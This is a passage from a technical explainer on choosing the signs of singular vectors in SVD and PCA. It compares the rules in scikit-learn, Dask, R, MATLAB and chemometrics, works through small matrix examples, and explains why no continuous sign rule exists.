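The new algorithm, covariance_eigh, computes the covariance matrix of the measured quantities and finds its eigenvectors, which are the v's. This is fast when there are many data points and few quantities, but it produces no u's, which a U-based rule needs. After the change, scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.decomposition._pca* selects covariance_eigh automatically for ordinary arrays with at most 1,000 columns and at least ten times as many rows as columns. The code then passes an empty U to svd_flip.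 It sets the switch to False for this and every other PCA algorithm.

Upgrading the library can therefore mirror a plot even though the data haven't changed. An example in the PCA documentation has the six data points (−1, −1), (−2, −1), (−3, −2), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 2). One version of the first pair is

- v₁ = (0.84, 0.54)
- u₁ = (−0.22, −0.35, −0.57, 0.22, 0.35, 0.57)

The new V-based rule keeps this version, (0.84, 0.54), because 0.84 is positive. Under the old U-based rule, the entries −0.57 and 0.57, which belong to the opposite points (−3, −2) and (3, 2), tie in absolute value. If the tie is exact, the code uses the first, −0.57, and flips the pair, so it returns (−0.84, −0.54).

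The change did not alter svd_flip or randomized_svd themselves. In version 1.9.0, both still use U by default:

| Function in scikit-learn | Vector that sets the sign |
|---|---|
| PCA, version 1.4.2 | u |
| PCA, TruncatedSVD and SparsePCA, from version 1.5 | v |
| randomized_svd, version 1.9.0 | u |
| svd_flip, version 1.9.0 | u, unless the user sets the switch to False |

When a matrix has more columns than rows, randomized_svd transposes it first to save time. This swaps the left and right vectors, putting the original u's in the place of the v's. The code therefore sets u_based_decision to False, so that svd_flip still uses the original u's to choose the signs.

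Another function in the same file calls randomized_svd with the sign correction turned off. It uses the result to find the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, and takes the sign of each eigenvalue from u·v. Flipping both u and v doesn't change u·v, so correcting their signs first is unnecessary.

Earlier scikit-learn documentation for PCA warned that fitting the same matrix twice could reverse the signs of the components. A similar warning remains in *Truncated SVD for sparse matrices, aka latent semantic analysis (LSA)*, even though the code below it now applies the V-based rule to both algorithms. The developers advise users to fit the data once and keep the fitted object. This is good advice whatever the sign rule, because new data will then use the same axes as the old.

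### Other rules, applied to the same matrix

Dask, a Python library for large datasets, also has a function called *svd_flip*, but its rule differs from scikit-learn's. Its documentation describes the aim as placing all the vectors in a "shared but arbitrary half-space". By default, the function adds up the entries of each v and flips the pair if the sum is negative. For the vector (2, 2, −3)/√17, the sum is positive, so Dask's rule would keep the sign that scikit-learn's rule reverses.

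R's two standard PCA functions treat signs differently. The princomp function has a fix_sign option, on by default, that makes the first loading of each component non-negative. The prcomp function has no such option and returns the signs its SVD routine produced. MATLAB's svd function does not adjust signs, as Tobler explained, but its pca function makes each component's largest loading in absolute value positive, as the V-based version of svd_flip does.

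These rules can disagree even on a matrix as small as A. PCA programs would normally centre the data first, but here we apply each rule to the uncentred A, starting from the singular vectors u₁ = (1, 0), v₁ = (1, 1)/√2, u₂ = (0, 1) and v₂ = (−1, 1)/√2. The rules give the following results.

| Rule | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry of u is positive (svd_flip by default) | keep | keep |
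| Largest entry of v is positive (scikit-learn's current PCA, MATLAB's pca) | keep | tie |
| Sum of u is positive (Dask's option) | keep | keep |
| Sum of v is positive (Dask by default) | keep | sum is zero |
| First entry of v is non-negative (princomp) | keep | flip |

The tie in the second row of the table is between −1/√2 and 1/√2. If the computer stores the two numbers with exactly the same absolute value, svd_flip uses the first and flips the pair to u₂ = (0, −1) and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2. But a computer can't store 1/√2 exactly, and rounding may make the absolute values differ in the last digit. If the second is larger, svd_flip leaves the pair unchanged. So two computers can apply the same rule to the same matrix and get opposite signs. Changes in the data can also reverse the signs when the two largest entries are nearly equal in absolute value.

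Other Python packages contain copies of *svd_flip*. Kossaifi, Hashemizadeh and Meyer include one in TensorLy, a library for tables with three or more dimensions, and credit scikit-learn in a comment. Ivy's *svd_flip* carries the same credit, and the PCA module of HyperSpy, a package for analysing scientific data, has a function with the same description. All three copies choose signs from U by default, while scikit-learn's PCA has used V since version 1.5, so a package that uses the copied default can return a component with the opposite sign from scikit-learn's.

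### Why the sum of u fails for centred data

Dask's option of using the sum of u works for A but breaks down in PCA. Let X be a centred data matrix, so that every column adds up to zero. If **1** is a column of ones, this means that **1**ᵀX = 0. For any singular pair with a positive σ, u = Xv/σ, so the sum of the entries of u is

**1**ᵀu = **1**ᵀXv/σ = 0

The entries of every left singular vector with a positive singular value therefore sum to zero. In the six-point example above, the entries −0.22, −0.35 and −0.57 of u₁ cancel 0.22, 0.35 and 0.57. The computed sum may be a number such as 0.0000000000000001 instead of zero, but rounding errors determine its sign, so they would also determine the sign of the component.

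Dask's default avoids this problem because centring the columns doesn't force the entries of each v to add up to zero. But they do add up to zero if every row of the matrix does, since v = Xᵀu/σ. This happens with transformer weights when a researcher absorbs the recentring part of the normalisation step into a matrix that reads from the residual stream. The entries of every read vector with a positive singular value then add up to zero, so under Dask's default, rounding error alone determines the vector's sign. The largest-entry rule still works in both cases, apart from ties.

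### Repeatable signs are not meaningful signs

According to its documentation, svd_flip is meant to ensure deterministic output, so the same data should give the same result. This is enough to make a software test pass or keep a plot from flipping between runs, but it doesn't give the positive direction any particular meaning. Bro and colleagues describe making the largest entry positive as ad hoc, and argue that it does not solve the problem of interpretation.

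Before scikit-learn 1.5, the user bsolomon1124 asked the developers, in *Add `u_based_decision` optionality to `sklearn.decomposition.PCA`*, to make the V-based rule available in PCA. The user's loadings all had the same sign, and a maintainer agreed that the V-based rule would give the direction the user expected. But the maintainer noted that if the user added a financial instrument that moved strongly against the "market-like" component, its negative loading might be the largest in absolute value. The V-based rule would then make that loading positive and the other loadings negative. The maintainer recommended writing a separate rule for the application and closed the request.

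A similar problem arises when researchers read singular vectors as lists of tokens. Applied to a write vector in GPT-2 small, svd_flip would set the sign from one of the vector's 768 entries, without using the token scores. The list would be in the same order each time, but whether "hot" or "cold" came at the top would be arbitrary.

An R function documented in *Truncated Singular Value Decomposition algorithm* lets the user keep the raw signs or correct them in one of two ways. One follows scikit-learn, and the other follows Bro and colleagues, who take the sign from the direction in which most of the data point.

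## How do chemometric rules take the sign from the data?

Bro and colleagues propose that a singular vector should point the same way as most of the data vectors it summarises. They accept that mathematics can't settle the sign, but argue that data analysis involves more than algebra. Their rule comes from chemometrics, the statistical analysis of chemical measurements. In that field, each row of a matrix is often a spectrum, a list of light intensities at different wavelengths. Intensities are positive, so a singular vector with only negative entries looks upside down to a chemist.

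### The two scores

Let X be a data matrix and (u, v) one of its singular pairs. The vector u has one entry for each row of X, so we can compare it with each column xⱼ. Likewise, we can compare v with each row rᵢ. The rule has three steps.

1. Compute the left score, L = Σⱼ sign(u·xⱼ)(u·xⱼ)², which adds up one term for each column.
2. Compute the right score, R = Σᵢ sign(v·rᵢ)(v·rᵢ)², which adds up one term for each row.
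3. If L and R have the same sign, keep the pair when both are positive and flip it when both are negative. If they have opposite signs, follow the one with the larger absolute value.

A column that points broadly along u has a positive dot product with it and raises L, while a column that points the other way lowers L. Step 3 is necessary because the matrix fixes the relative sign of u and v, so we can't reverse u alone even if L is negative and R is positive.

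For the matrix A from the worked example, with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1), the scores are as follows.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| u | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| v | (1, 1)/√2 | (−1, 1)/√2 |
| Dot products of u with the columns | 2 and 2 | −1 and 1 |
| Left score L | 4 + 4 = 8 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| Dot products of v with the rows | 2√2 and 0 | 0 and √2 |
| Right score R | 8 + 0 = 8 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

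Both scores are positive for the first pair, so the rule keeps it. For the second pair, the two columns have equal and opposite components along u₂, so L is zero and R determines the sign. If a library returned the second pair flipped, R would be −2 and the rule would flip it back.

The rule squares each dot product, so one large value can outweigh several smaller ones. If nine columns each have a dot product of 1 with u and a tenth has −4, then L = 9 − 16 = −7. The left score alone would therefore flip u to point away from nine of the ten columns.

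### The rule needs only the singular vectors

For an exact SVD, we can compute both scores without going back to the data. Since Xᵀu = σv, the dot product of u with column j is u·xⱼ = σvⱼ, where vⱼ is the j-th entry of v. The left score is therefore

L = σ² Σⱼ sign(vⱼ)vⱼ²

The sum adds the squares of v's positive entries and subtracts the squares of its negative entries. We can call the result the balance of v and write it b(v). It lies between −1 and 1, because v has length one. Similarly, v·rᵢ = σuᵢ, so

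L = σ²b(v) and R = σ²b(u)

The score that compares u with the columns depends on the entries of v, and the score that compares v with the rows depends on the entries of u. For the second singular pair of A, b(v₂) = −½ + ½ = 0 and b(u₂) = 1. Multiplying by σ² = 2 gives the scores 0 and 2 again.

Step 3 also becomes simpler, because the sum of two numbers has the sign of the one with the larger absolute value, whether or not their signs agree. The whole rule is therefore to flip the pair if b(u) + b(v) is negative. Applied to a transformer's weight matrix, this rule compares the singular vectors with the weights themselves. Using the network's activations as the data would be a different rule.

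Without the squares, the left score is Σⱼ u·xⱼ = σΣⱼvⱼ, which has the same sign as the sum of v's entries. Dask uses this sum by default. The squares can reverse this sign. For example, if v = (2, 2, −3)/√17, the sum of its entries is positive, but the balance is (4 + 4 − 9)/17 = −1/17.

Before scoring one pair, the algorithm in the 2007 report also subtracts all the other terms σuvᵀ from X, which this derivation doesn't need. The subtraction doesn't change any of the dot products in an SVD, because the u's are perpendicular to one another, as are the v's. Bro and colleagues include it for related methods with correlated components, such as multivariate curve resolution, which estimates the spectra of the separate chemicals in a mixture.

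When components are correlated, a data point's dot product with a component can have the opposite sign from that component's coefficient. For example, let two components be p = (1, 0) and q = (0.6, 0.8), and let a data point be −p + 3q = (0.8, 2.4). The coefficient of p is −1, but the point's dot product with p is 0.8, because q points partly along p. Subtracting 3q leaves −p, whose dot product with p is −1.

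### An error in the printed algorithm

When L and R, the scores for u and v, have opposite signs, Bro and colleagues say in their text to keep the sign of the score with the larger absolute value. The pseudocode in the 2007 report compares L and R without taking absolute values. If L < R, it reverses the sign of L; otherwise, it reverses the sign of R. It then multiplies u by the sign of L and v by the sign of R.

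The matrix B with rows (2, 2, −3) and (4, 4, −6) has only one singular pair with a positive singular value, u = (1, 2)/√5 and v = (2, 2, −3)/√17, with σ² = 85. Both rows are positive multiples of v, so R has its maximum value, 85. The squared dot products of u with the columns are 20, 20 and 45, and the last dot product is negative, so L = 20 + 20 − 45 = −5.

The scores have opposite signs. The larger in absolute value, 85, is positive, so the rule in the text keeps the pair. If a library returns the flipped pair, the scores are 5 and −85, and the rule flips it back. Both starting points give the same pair, with v pointing along the rows.

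The printed pseudocode leaves both starting points unchanged. When the two scores have opposite signs, the smaller one is always the negative one. The pseudocode makes that score positive, so both scores end up positive and the pseudocode flips neither vector. The output then keeps whatever sign the SVD routine returned.

The journal article appeared in 2008. Bro, Acar and Kolda's *Erratum* (2008) replaced Step 3 of its algorithm because an error was introduced there during correction. Readers who use the 2007 report still need to add the absolute values.

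The pseudocode also mishandles a score of exactly zero. The sign function usually returns 0 for an input of 0, so for the second pair of A, where L = 0, the algorithm would multiply u₂ by zero. A program can avoid both faults by computing L + R, using the sign of that sum for both vectors, and treating a sum of zero as positive.

At least one program based on the algorithm also lacks the absolute values. In *R/svd_align.R*, Moulder, Martynova and Kumar (2021) translate it into R and compare the raw scores. Their code introduces two more errors. If L is positive and R is negative, it reverses v but not u, so the terms no longer add up to the original matrix. The loop that should visit every pair resets its counter to 1 on each pass, so it corrects only the first pair.

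A second R package, rwig, may have the same problem. The example in its *Truncated SVD* uses a matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, −4), and prints σ₁u₁ as (−2.69, 4.35) with no sign correction. The scores for that version are L = −23.4 and R = 11.7, so the rule should flip it. But the "auto" option, which appears to be the package's version of the Bro rule, prints the same signs, as the algorithm would without absolute values.

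### Is it better than the largest-entry rule?

Bro and colleagues' first example does not support their objection that the largest-entry rule fails to help with interpretation. In the table on drinking and health from *Time* magazine, their rule flips MATLAB's all-negative v₁ because both balances are −1. The largest-entry rule flips it too, because the largest entry in magnitude is −0.889, for heart disease. The two rules always agree on the first pair of singular vectors of an all-positive matrix.

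The matrix B supports the objection. A rule that makes v's largest entry in absolute value positive returns (−2, −2, 3)/√17, which points exactly opposite to both rows. An analyst who looked only at v would see a profile that neither row has.

By default, svd_flip uses the largest entry of u to set the sign. This gives the better answer for B, because both entries of u are positive. For the transpose of B, u and v swap places and the default gives the worse answer. The data-based rule makes the same choice for a matrix and its transpose, because b(u) + b(v) doesn't change when u and v are swapped.

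The rules often agree in practice. If the square of one entry is more than half the sum of squares, that entry alone determines the sign of the balance. In the *Time* table, the heart disease entry accounts for 79% of the squared length of v₁, so the rules agree there. They can differ when the squared length is spread over many entries. For (2, 2, 2, −3)/√21, the balance is (12 − 9)/21, which is positive, but the entry with the largest absolute value is negative.

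### The experiments

In two experiments, Bro and colleagues compare their rule with the signs MATLAB returned. Neither experiment includes the largest-entry rule, so the results show that correcting the signs helps, but not that their correction is the best.

The first experiment uses the eigenfaces described earlier. With the rule, the three eigenfaces kept the same signs from run to run. Bro and colleagues add that the corrected faces look like positives, not photographic negatives. That description makes sense for the first eigenface, which is close to an average photograph. It means less for the second, if they used the raw pixel values. A vector perpendicular to an all-positive one must have entries of both signs, so the second eigenface makes some pixels lighter and others darker with either sign.

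The second experiment uses a bootstrap, which estimates how uncertain a result is by repeating the analysis on resampled data. The data were 61 fluorescence spectra, each measured at 201 wavelengths, which together contained three underlying components. Bro and colleagues drew 61 rows with replacement, computed the first three right singular vectors, and repeated this 100 times. When they overlaid the curves, some raw curves were upside down. After sign correction, the curves for each component lined up.

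A sign flip can ruin this kind of calculation. Suppose an entry of v is 0.15 in 50 runs and −0.15 in another 50, only because the sign of v flipped. The average is then 0 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so a stable entry looks like noise. With consistent signs, the average is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0. Cross-validation, in which an analyst fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, can have the same problem. Bro and colleagues mention a 1982 method by Eastment and Krzanowski that combines two PCA models fitted to slightly different data and needs a "parity check" to deal with mismatched signs.

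For these uses, the signs only have to match between runs. A bootstrap would work just as well if every curve were upside down. The claim that a sign is meaningful is stronger, and its evidence comes from data such as spectra, where the analyst already knows the correct curve is positive.

### Centred and balanced data

PCA normally uses centred data, which surround the origin, so there may be no direction in which most of the points lie. In the *Time* table, for example, five countries have heart disease rates above the average and five below.

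The right score can still favour one side, because it adds squares. Russia and the Czech Republic are far above the average, and no country is equally far below it. For the heart disease column alone, the squared deviations add up to about 68,100 above the average and 42,400 below, so the right score favours high heart disease as the positive end.

More generally, on centred data the sign of the right score tends to match the side with the longer tail, even if most of the points lie on the other side. Suppose that one of 100 data points lies at 99 along v and the rest lie at −1, so their positions sum to zero. Then R = 99² − 99 = 9,702, which is 98% of its maximum. Unless the left score has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude, the rule points v towards the one outlier and away from the other 99 points.

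This choice may be reasonable, but it needs a different justification from the one Bro and colleagues give. A function in fMRItools, an R package for brain imaging, makes the same kind of choice explicitly. According to *Sign match ICA results*, the function flips each estimated source signal so that its skew is positive, which usually means that the longer tail is on the positive side. The signals come from independent component analysis, which also leaves signs undetermined.

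If centred data are symmetric, the right score is close to zero and the left score usually determines the sign. The six points in scikit-learn's PCA example are (−1, −1), (−2, −1), (−3, −2) and their opposites, so R = 0. Both entries of v₁ = (0.84, 0.54) are positive, so L = σ₁² = 39.7 and the rule keeps this sign. The largest-entry rule based on u gave a tie for these points.

Combining the two scores doesn't always determine the sign. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) has u = v = (1, −1)/√2, and both scores are zero. Bro and colleagues acknowledge that the sign is arbitrary in such extreme cases, because the data vectors point equally in both directions.

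The rule also fails when both scores are large but cancel. If every entry of X is negative, as in a table of log probabilities, taking v₁ all positive makes u₁ all negative. The left score is then σ₁² and the right score is −σ₁², because u₁ points along the columns while v₁ points against the rows. Flipping both vectors swaps the scores. The data have an obvious direction, but u₁ and v₁ cannot both follow it because their relative sign is fixed. The two choices of sign therefore tie exactly, and rounding error may determine the result.

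The same tie occurs in any symmetric matrix with a negative eigenvalue, if no other eigenvalue has the same absolute value. Then u = −v, so b(u) = −b(v), and the two scores cancel. A program that handles such matrices needs an extra rule, such as taking the sign from the left score when the two cancel up to rounding.

### Data with three or more dimensions

Chemists often collect data that don't fit in a single table. A fluorescence experiment may record an intensity for each sample, each wavelength of light shone on it, and each wavelength the sample emits, which gives a three-way array. *Solving the sign indeterminacy for multiway models* (Bro, Leardi and Johnsen, 2013) extends the rule to three models for such data.

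The simplest model, PARAFAC, writes the array as a sum of terms built from three vectors, a, b and c. Each term contributes aᵢbⱼcₖ to the entry at position (i, j, k). Reversing any two of the three vectors leaves the product unchanged, so each term has four versions:

- (a, b, c)
- (−a, −b, c)
- (−a, b, −c)
- (a, −b, −c)

To score a, the method rearranges the array into a matrix whose columns have the same length as a, then computes the left score of a on that matrix. It scores b and c in the same way. If an even number of scores are negative, it reverses the vectors with negative scores. If the number is odd, it can't follow all three scores, so it treats the one with the smallest absolute value as if it had the opposite sign.

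Suppose the scores for a, b and c are 10, −6 and 1. Only b has a negative score, but reversing b alone would change the model. The method therefore also reverses c, whose score is positive but the smallest in absolute value. The new scores are 10, 6 and −1, which add up to 15, more than in any of the other three versions. With only two vectors, the procedure is the same as the original rule with its absolute values in place.

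Signs are harder to choose in the Tucker3 model because it combines every vector in one dimension with every vector in the others and stores the weights of the combinations in a "core" array. A vector may therefore have a different preferred direction in each combination, and Bro and colleagues admit that any general convention will be somewhat ad hoc. They first choose the sign of each vector separately and compensate by changing signs in the core. Then, if one of the largest core entries is negative, they reverse whichever of its three vectors has the weakest score, because they consider a negative core entry as unnatural as a negative singular value.

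Their example is a set of pollen counts from near Tortona in northern Italy, covering 16 plant families over 40 weeks of each year from 2006 to 2010. After sign correction, the plots for weeks and plant families point in matching directions, so a reader can see which families release pollen in spring and which in autumn.

The PARAFAC2 model lets one set of profiles vary between samples. This suits gas chromatography, in which a compound may leave the instrument at a slightly different time in each run. However, this flexibility also lets the sign of a component flip separately in each sample. In a model of red wine samples, two of the three components had entirely negative mass spectra before correction, and one of the two components in a model of cheese samples was also inverted. The rule corrected the signs in both models.

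A mass spectrum can't be negative, so these results confirm that the rule finds the right sign when there is one. But the rule is least needed for this kind of data, because a chemist could have corrected the signs by eye. Bro and colleagues make the same point about spectroscopy. They also make a more modest claim about ordinary matrices than the 2007 report did, calling the ambiguity there "of moderate consequence". A sample with a high score has high values on the variables with high loadings, and this remains true when the scores and loadings are flipped together.

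Helwig (2013) instead uses an outside variable to choose the signs in PARAFAC2. Helwig's *resign* function, in the R package multiway, correlates a component with a variable that the user supplies and takes the sign from the correlation. This gives the positive end a definite meaning. For example, a component signed by patients' anxiety ratings would be positive where anxiety tends to be higher. However, the user has to have such a variable and defend the choice of it.

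### Current versions of the rule

Bro's *Sign correction in SVD and PCA* is a MATLAB version of the original rule, and the University of Copenhagen lists a later version that also covers the three multiway models.

*Post-processing*, from the documentation of the Python package tlviz, describes a function that applies the rule to matrices and multiway arrays. For an SVD, it gives the short form derived above, in which the sign of u depends on the squared entries of v. It also documents a variant for correlated components, which replaces each dot product with a least-squares estimate of how much of the component the data point contains. For the point (0.8, 2.4) in the earlier example, this estimate for p is −1, so no separate subtraction is needed.

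However, the function does not compare scores across dimensions. In the *Source code for tlviz.postprocessing*, by Roald and Moe, one dimension (the last by default) has no score of its own and absorbs the sign changes from the others. For a matrix, this leaves only the left score. Given B with u = (1, 2)/√5, the function would compute L = −5 and flip the pair, although the right score of 85 is strong evidence for keeping it. The user can avoid this by choosing which dimension should follow the data. In the documentation's example, the samples are columns, so the left score is the relevant one.

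*Denoising Functional Maps* (Zhuravlev, Lähner and Golyanik, 2025) adapts the idea to a problem with no data matrix: matching points on one three-dimensional shape, such as a human body, to points on another. The method describes each shape by eigenvectors that assign a number to every point on its surface. A shape with n eigenvectors has 2ⁿ sign combinations, and a model trained on all of them would need much more data.

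Since there are no data vectors to set the eigenvectors' signs, a neural network computes a reference vector for each eigenvector from the geometry of the shape. The method then chooses the sign that makes the eigenvector's dot product with its reference positive, weighting each point by the surface area around it. Training uses eigenvectors with random signs and no human labels. As in Helwig's method, the sign depends on a reference chosen for the task, but here the reference only has to make the signs consistent across shapes.

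## Can any rule give stable signs?

No sign rule is stable for all matrices with at least two rows and two columns, even if we allow only those whose singular values are well separated. A stable rule would be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the matrix would cause only a small change in the singular vectors it returns. The rules that software packages and chemometricians use all fail at particular matrices, such as those where two entries tie, and a better rule could only change which matrices cause failures.

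### A path that reverses the vectors

Let R(t) be the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by an angle t, and let

W(t) = R(t) diag(2, 1) R(t)ᵀ

where diag(2, 1) is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. For every t, the singular values of W(t) are 2 and 1, and the first singular pair is u₁ = v₁ = (cos t, sin t) or its negative. Suppose we start at t = 0° with v₁ = (1, 0) and increase t. At each angle the two versions of v₁ point in opposite directions, so we can't switch between them without a jump. We have to keep (cos t, sin t).

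| t | Rows of W(t) | v₁ without jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 45° | (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 90° | (1, 0) and (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 135° | (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| 180° | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

At 180° the matrix is back where it began, but u₁, v₁ and both vectors of the second pair have reversed. A rule has to return the same vectors for the same matrix, so its output must jump somewhere on the way. This holds for any rule, including one that uses the whole matrix, a fixed reference vector or a trained neural network. The argument extends to larger matrices if we put W(t) in the top left corner and smaller, distinct singular values along the rest of the diagonal.

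There is an exception when one side has only one dimension. If W is a single nonzero column w, v is the number 1 or −1. Always choosing v = 1 gives u = w/|w|, which changes continuously with w.

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove a related theorem. Its simplest case concerns choosing between a vector and its negative, which no continuous rule can do for all unit vectors in a plane. These vectors form a circle, and pairing each with its negative gives a second circle, because half a turn of the first leads back to the same pair. A continuous rule would convert one trip round the circle of pairs into a closed trip round the original circle, with some whole number of turns, k. Each turn of the original circle passes every pair twice, so this trip would go round the circle of pairs 2k times. But it must go round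 exactly once, and 2k cannot equal 1 when k is a whole number.

The theorem concerns canonicalization, which means converting an input to a standard form before giving it to a neural network. A sign rule used in this way can make the output jump even if the network is continuous. A plain average over versions of the input avoids the jump only if it always includes both v and −v. The drawback is that a token's scores along v and −v then average to zero.

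*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (Lin and Levie, 2025) instead uses the network to choose the version of the input. For each class, the classifier scores the possible versions and keeps the highest score. With two signs, the result is the larger of f(v) and f(−v), which is continuous if f is. The preferred sign can still switch, but only where both signs give the same score.

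### The tie inside the loop

The singular values of W(t) never come close to each other, but the path is a circle centred on diag(1.5, 1.5), whose singular values are both 1.5. This is because W(t) equals diag(1.5, 1.5) plus ½ times the matrix with rows (cos 2t, sin 2t) and (sin 2t, −cos 2t).

Dieci and Pugliese show in *Two-Parameter SVD* that this is a general pattern. When a matrix depends smoothly on two parameters, its singular values typically meet only at isolated points. If a loop encloses one typical meeting point, the left and right singular vectors for the two values that meet there come back reversed, however large the loop is. If it encloses none, the vectors return unchanged. Physical chemists had already noticed the same reversal in eigenvectors.

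So a sign rule can be continuous on a limited set of matrices, such as all matrices close to a given matrix with distinct singular values, but not on a set that contains a loop like W(t).

### Where each rule jumps

On the path W(t), the largest-entry rule keeps v₁ = (cos t, sin t) until 135°, where the entries are −0.71 and 0.71. Past 135°, the negative entry is larger in magnitude, so the rule flips the vector. At 134°, W(t) has the rows (1.483, −0.500) and (−0.500, 1.517), and the rule returns (−0.69, 0.72). At 136°, the two diagonal entries have swapped, a change of only 0.035 in each, and the rule returns (0.72, −0.69).

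Dask's sum rule and the squared-entry rule of Bro and colleagues also jump at 135°, where the positive and negative entries cancel. The rule in R's princomp, which uses only the first entry, jumps at 90°. In general, the largest-entry rule jumps where the largest positive and largest negative entries tie in size. The sum rule jumps where the entries sum to zero, and the squared-entry rule jumps where b(u) + b(v) = 0.

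Exact ties are rare among random matrices but common in structured ones, as *LexiCan* (Sanchez, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) found with molecules. The paper chooses a standard orientation for each molecule by sorting its atoms. It proves that this method is continuous around almost every arrangement of atoms, though no method can be continuous around all of them. Many real molecules are symmetric, however, and a method based on PCA remained unstable on these. Some disturbances caused a large change in its result even as they shrank towards zero. The sorting method had no jumps in 64,000 trials with disturbances of size 10⁻⁸.

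### How close is a typical vector to a jump?

A unit vector pointing in a random direction in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's residual stream, has entries with a typical size of 1/√768, or 0.036. The largest entry in absolute value is about 0.12 on average, and the next is about 0.11. These two have the same sign in half of all cases, so swapping their order wouldn't change the chosen sign. The largest positive and largest negative entries differ in absolute value by about 0.014 on average.

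Suppose that noise turns the vector by 6° in a random direction. Each entry changes by about 0.004, which is often enough to close the gap. The last two columns below are estimates for such random vectors. For the squared-entry rule, the estimates assume that noise turns u and v by the same angle.

| Rule | Chance of a flip after a 6° turn | After a 0.6° turn |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry | about 9% | about 1% |
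| Squared entries | about 4% | about 0.4% |
| Sum of entries | 3.3% | 0.33% |

No rule that uses only v can do better here than the sum rule. Turning v in a fixed plane takes it to −v in 30 steps of 6°. A rule that never flipped the sign would keep both v at the start and −v at the end, but it can return only one of them. At least one of the 30 steps must therefore cause a flip, so a random step has at least a 1 in 30 (3.3%) chance of causing one. The sum rule achieves this minimum because the sum changes sign only once over the 30 steps.

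Singular vectors of trained weights aren't random directions. If one entry is much larger in magnitude than the rest, the largest-entry rule is far more stable than in the table. An analyst can check this by comparing the magnitudes of the largest positive and most negative entries before relying on the sign.

### The same network in different coordinates

A sign rule that uses the entries of a vector also depends on the coordinate axes, and we can rotate the axes of the residual stream without changing what the network computes. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). We replace every stream vector x by Qx, multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by Q on the left, and multiply each matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ on the right. A reading matrix M then computes MQᵀQx = Mx, so the logits stay the same. An OV matrix W becomes QWQᵀ, and each of its singular pairs (u,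 v) becomes (Qu, Qv).

Normalisation complicates this slightly. Rotations preserve length, so they don't affect the division by the vector's size once we have absorbed the learned scaling of each coordinate into the weights. But some networks also subtract the mean of the entries, which removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1), and most rotations move that direction. In such a network, we must either choose a Q that maps (1, 1, …, 1) to itself or its negative, or first centre everything the network writes to the stream. After centring, the subtraction has no effect, so we can drop it.

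The simplest example is multiplying every coordinate by −1, which is a rotation when the number of dimensions is even. In the four-token example, "hot" had the vector (0.9, 0.1) and u₁ was (1, 0), so "hot" scored 0.9. After the rotation, "hot" has the vector (−0.9, −0.1) and u₁ is (−1, 0), so the score is still 0.9. But the largest-entry rule then flips u₁ back to (1, 0). "Hot" now scores −0.9 and "cold" has the top score of 0.8, so the list of tokens is reversed even though the network and the rule are the same.

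This example shows that no rule using only the OV matrix W, including the largest-entry rule, can be independent of the coordinates. Reversing every coordinate turns W into (−1)W(−1), which is W, so the rule must return the same numbers before and after, although they now describe the opposite directions. The sign has to come from something outside the matrix that rotates with the stream, such as the token embeddings, whose dot products with u and v don't change.

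Centring the write weights, which means subtracting each column's mean from that column, causes a separate problem for the sum rule. Every column of the centred matrix sums to zero so, as with centred data in PCA, the entries of every write vector with a positive singular value also sum to zero. The sum rule switches sign at exactly this value. If a researcher also absorbs the recentring step into the read side of an OV matrix, the read vectors have the same problem, and rounding error determines the sign under both versions of Dask's rule.

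### Following the signs along a path

When matrices form a sequence, such as a model's weights at successive stages of training, we can carry the signs from one matrix to the next. Bunse-Gerstner, Byers and colleagues (1991), in *Numerical computation of an analytic singular value decomposition*, developed a method for a path of matrices E(t) that is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. They factor it as E(t) = X(t)S(t)Y(t)ᵀ, where S is diagonal, the columns of X and Y are the singular vectors, and all three factors are also analytic.

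As in the signal-processing example of Bakhit and colleagues, singular values may become negative or change order. On the path E(t) = diag(2, 1 − t), for instance, u₂ and v₂ both stay at (0, 1) as t passes 1, and the second singular value becomes negative.

Mehrmann and Rath (1993), in *Numerical Methods for the Computation of Analytic Singular Value Decompositions*, carry out each step as follows.

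1. Compute an ordinary SVD of the next matrix.
2. Match each old left vector with the new one that has the largest dot product with it in absolute value.
3. Flip any new u whose dot product with its old counterpart is negative, and do the same for each v separately.
4. If only one vector of a pair has flipped, make the singular value negative.

The SVD at the starting point determines all later signs, provided that no two singular values there have the same absolute value. But the sign at any later matrix depends on the route taken to it. If we follow W(t) from 0° to 90°, v₁ becomes (0, 1). If we turn the other way, to −90°, we reach the same matrix, but v₁ becomes (0, −1). This dependence on the route is how the method avoids the impossibility argument, but it is also why the method can't provide a standard sign for a matrix on its own.

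Singular vectors are hard to follow where singular values meet. According to *Avoided crossings, degeneracies and Berry phases in the spectrum of quantum noise* (2025), an analytic path always has analytic factors, but on a path that is only smooth, the vectors can jump at such a point. With two parameters, the singular vectors can't be continuous around a typical meeting point, according to *Cusp bifurcations* (2024).

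Measurement noise also causes problems. For the complex matrices that Bakhit and colleagues study, random errors almost surely prevent the singular values from crossing each other or passing through zero. The values come close and then move away again, and where two would have crossed, their vectors swap over a short stretch of the path. Following the noisy path accurately therefore leads to different vectors than following the noise-free one.

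### Rules that can decline to choose

Another response is to assign no sign when the vector provides no basis for choosing one. Ma, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Laplacian Canonization*, developed such a rule for neural networks that process graphs, such as molecules, whose atoms are joined by bonds. These networks often describe each atom's position in the graph using eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from its connections. Each eigenvector has one entry per atom, and its sign is arbitrary.

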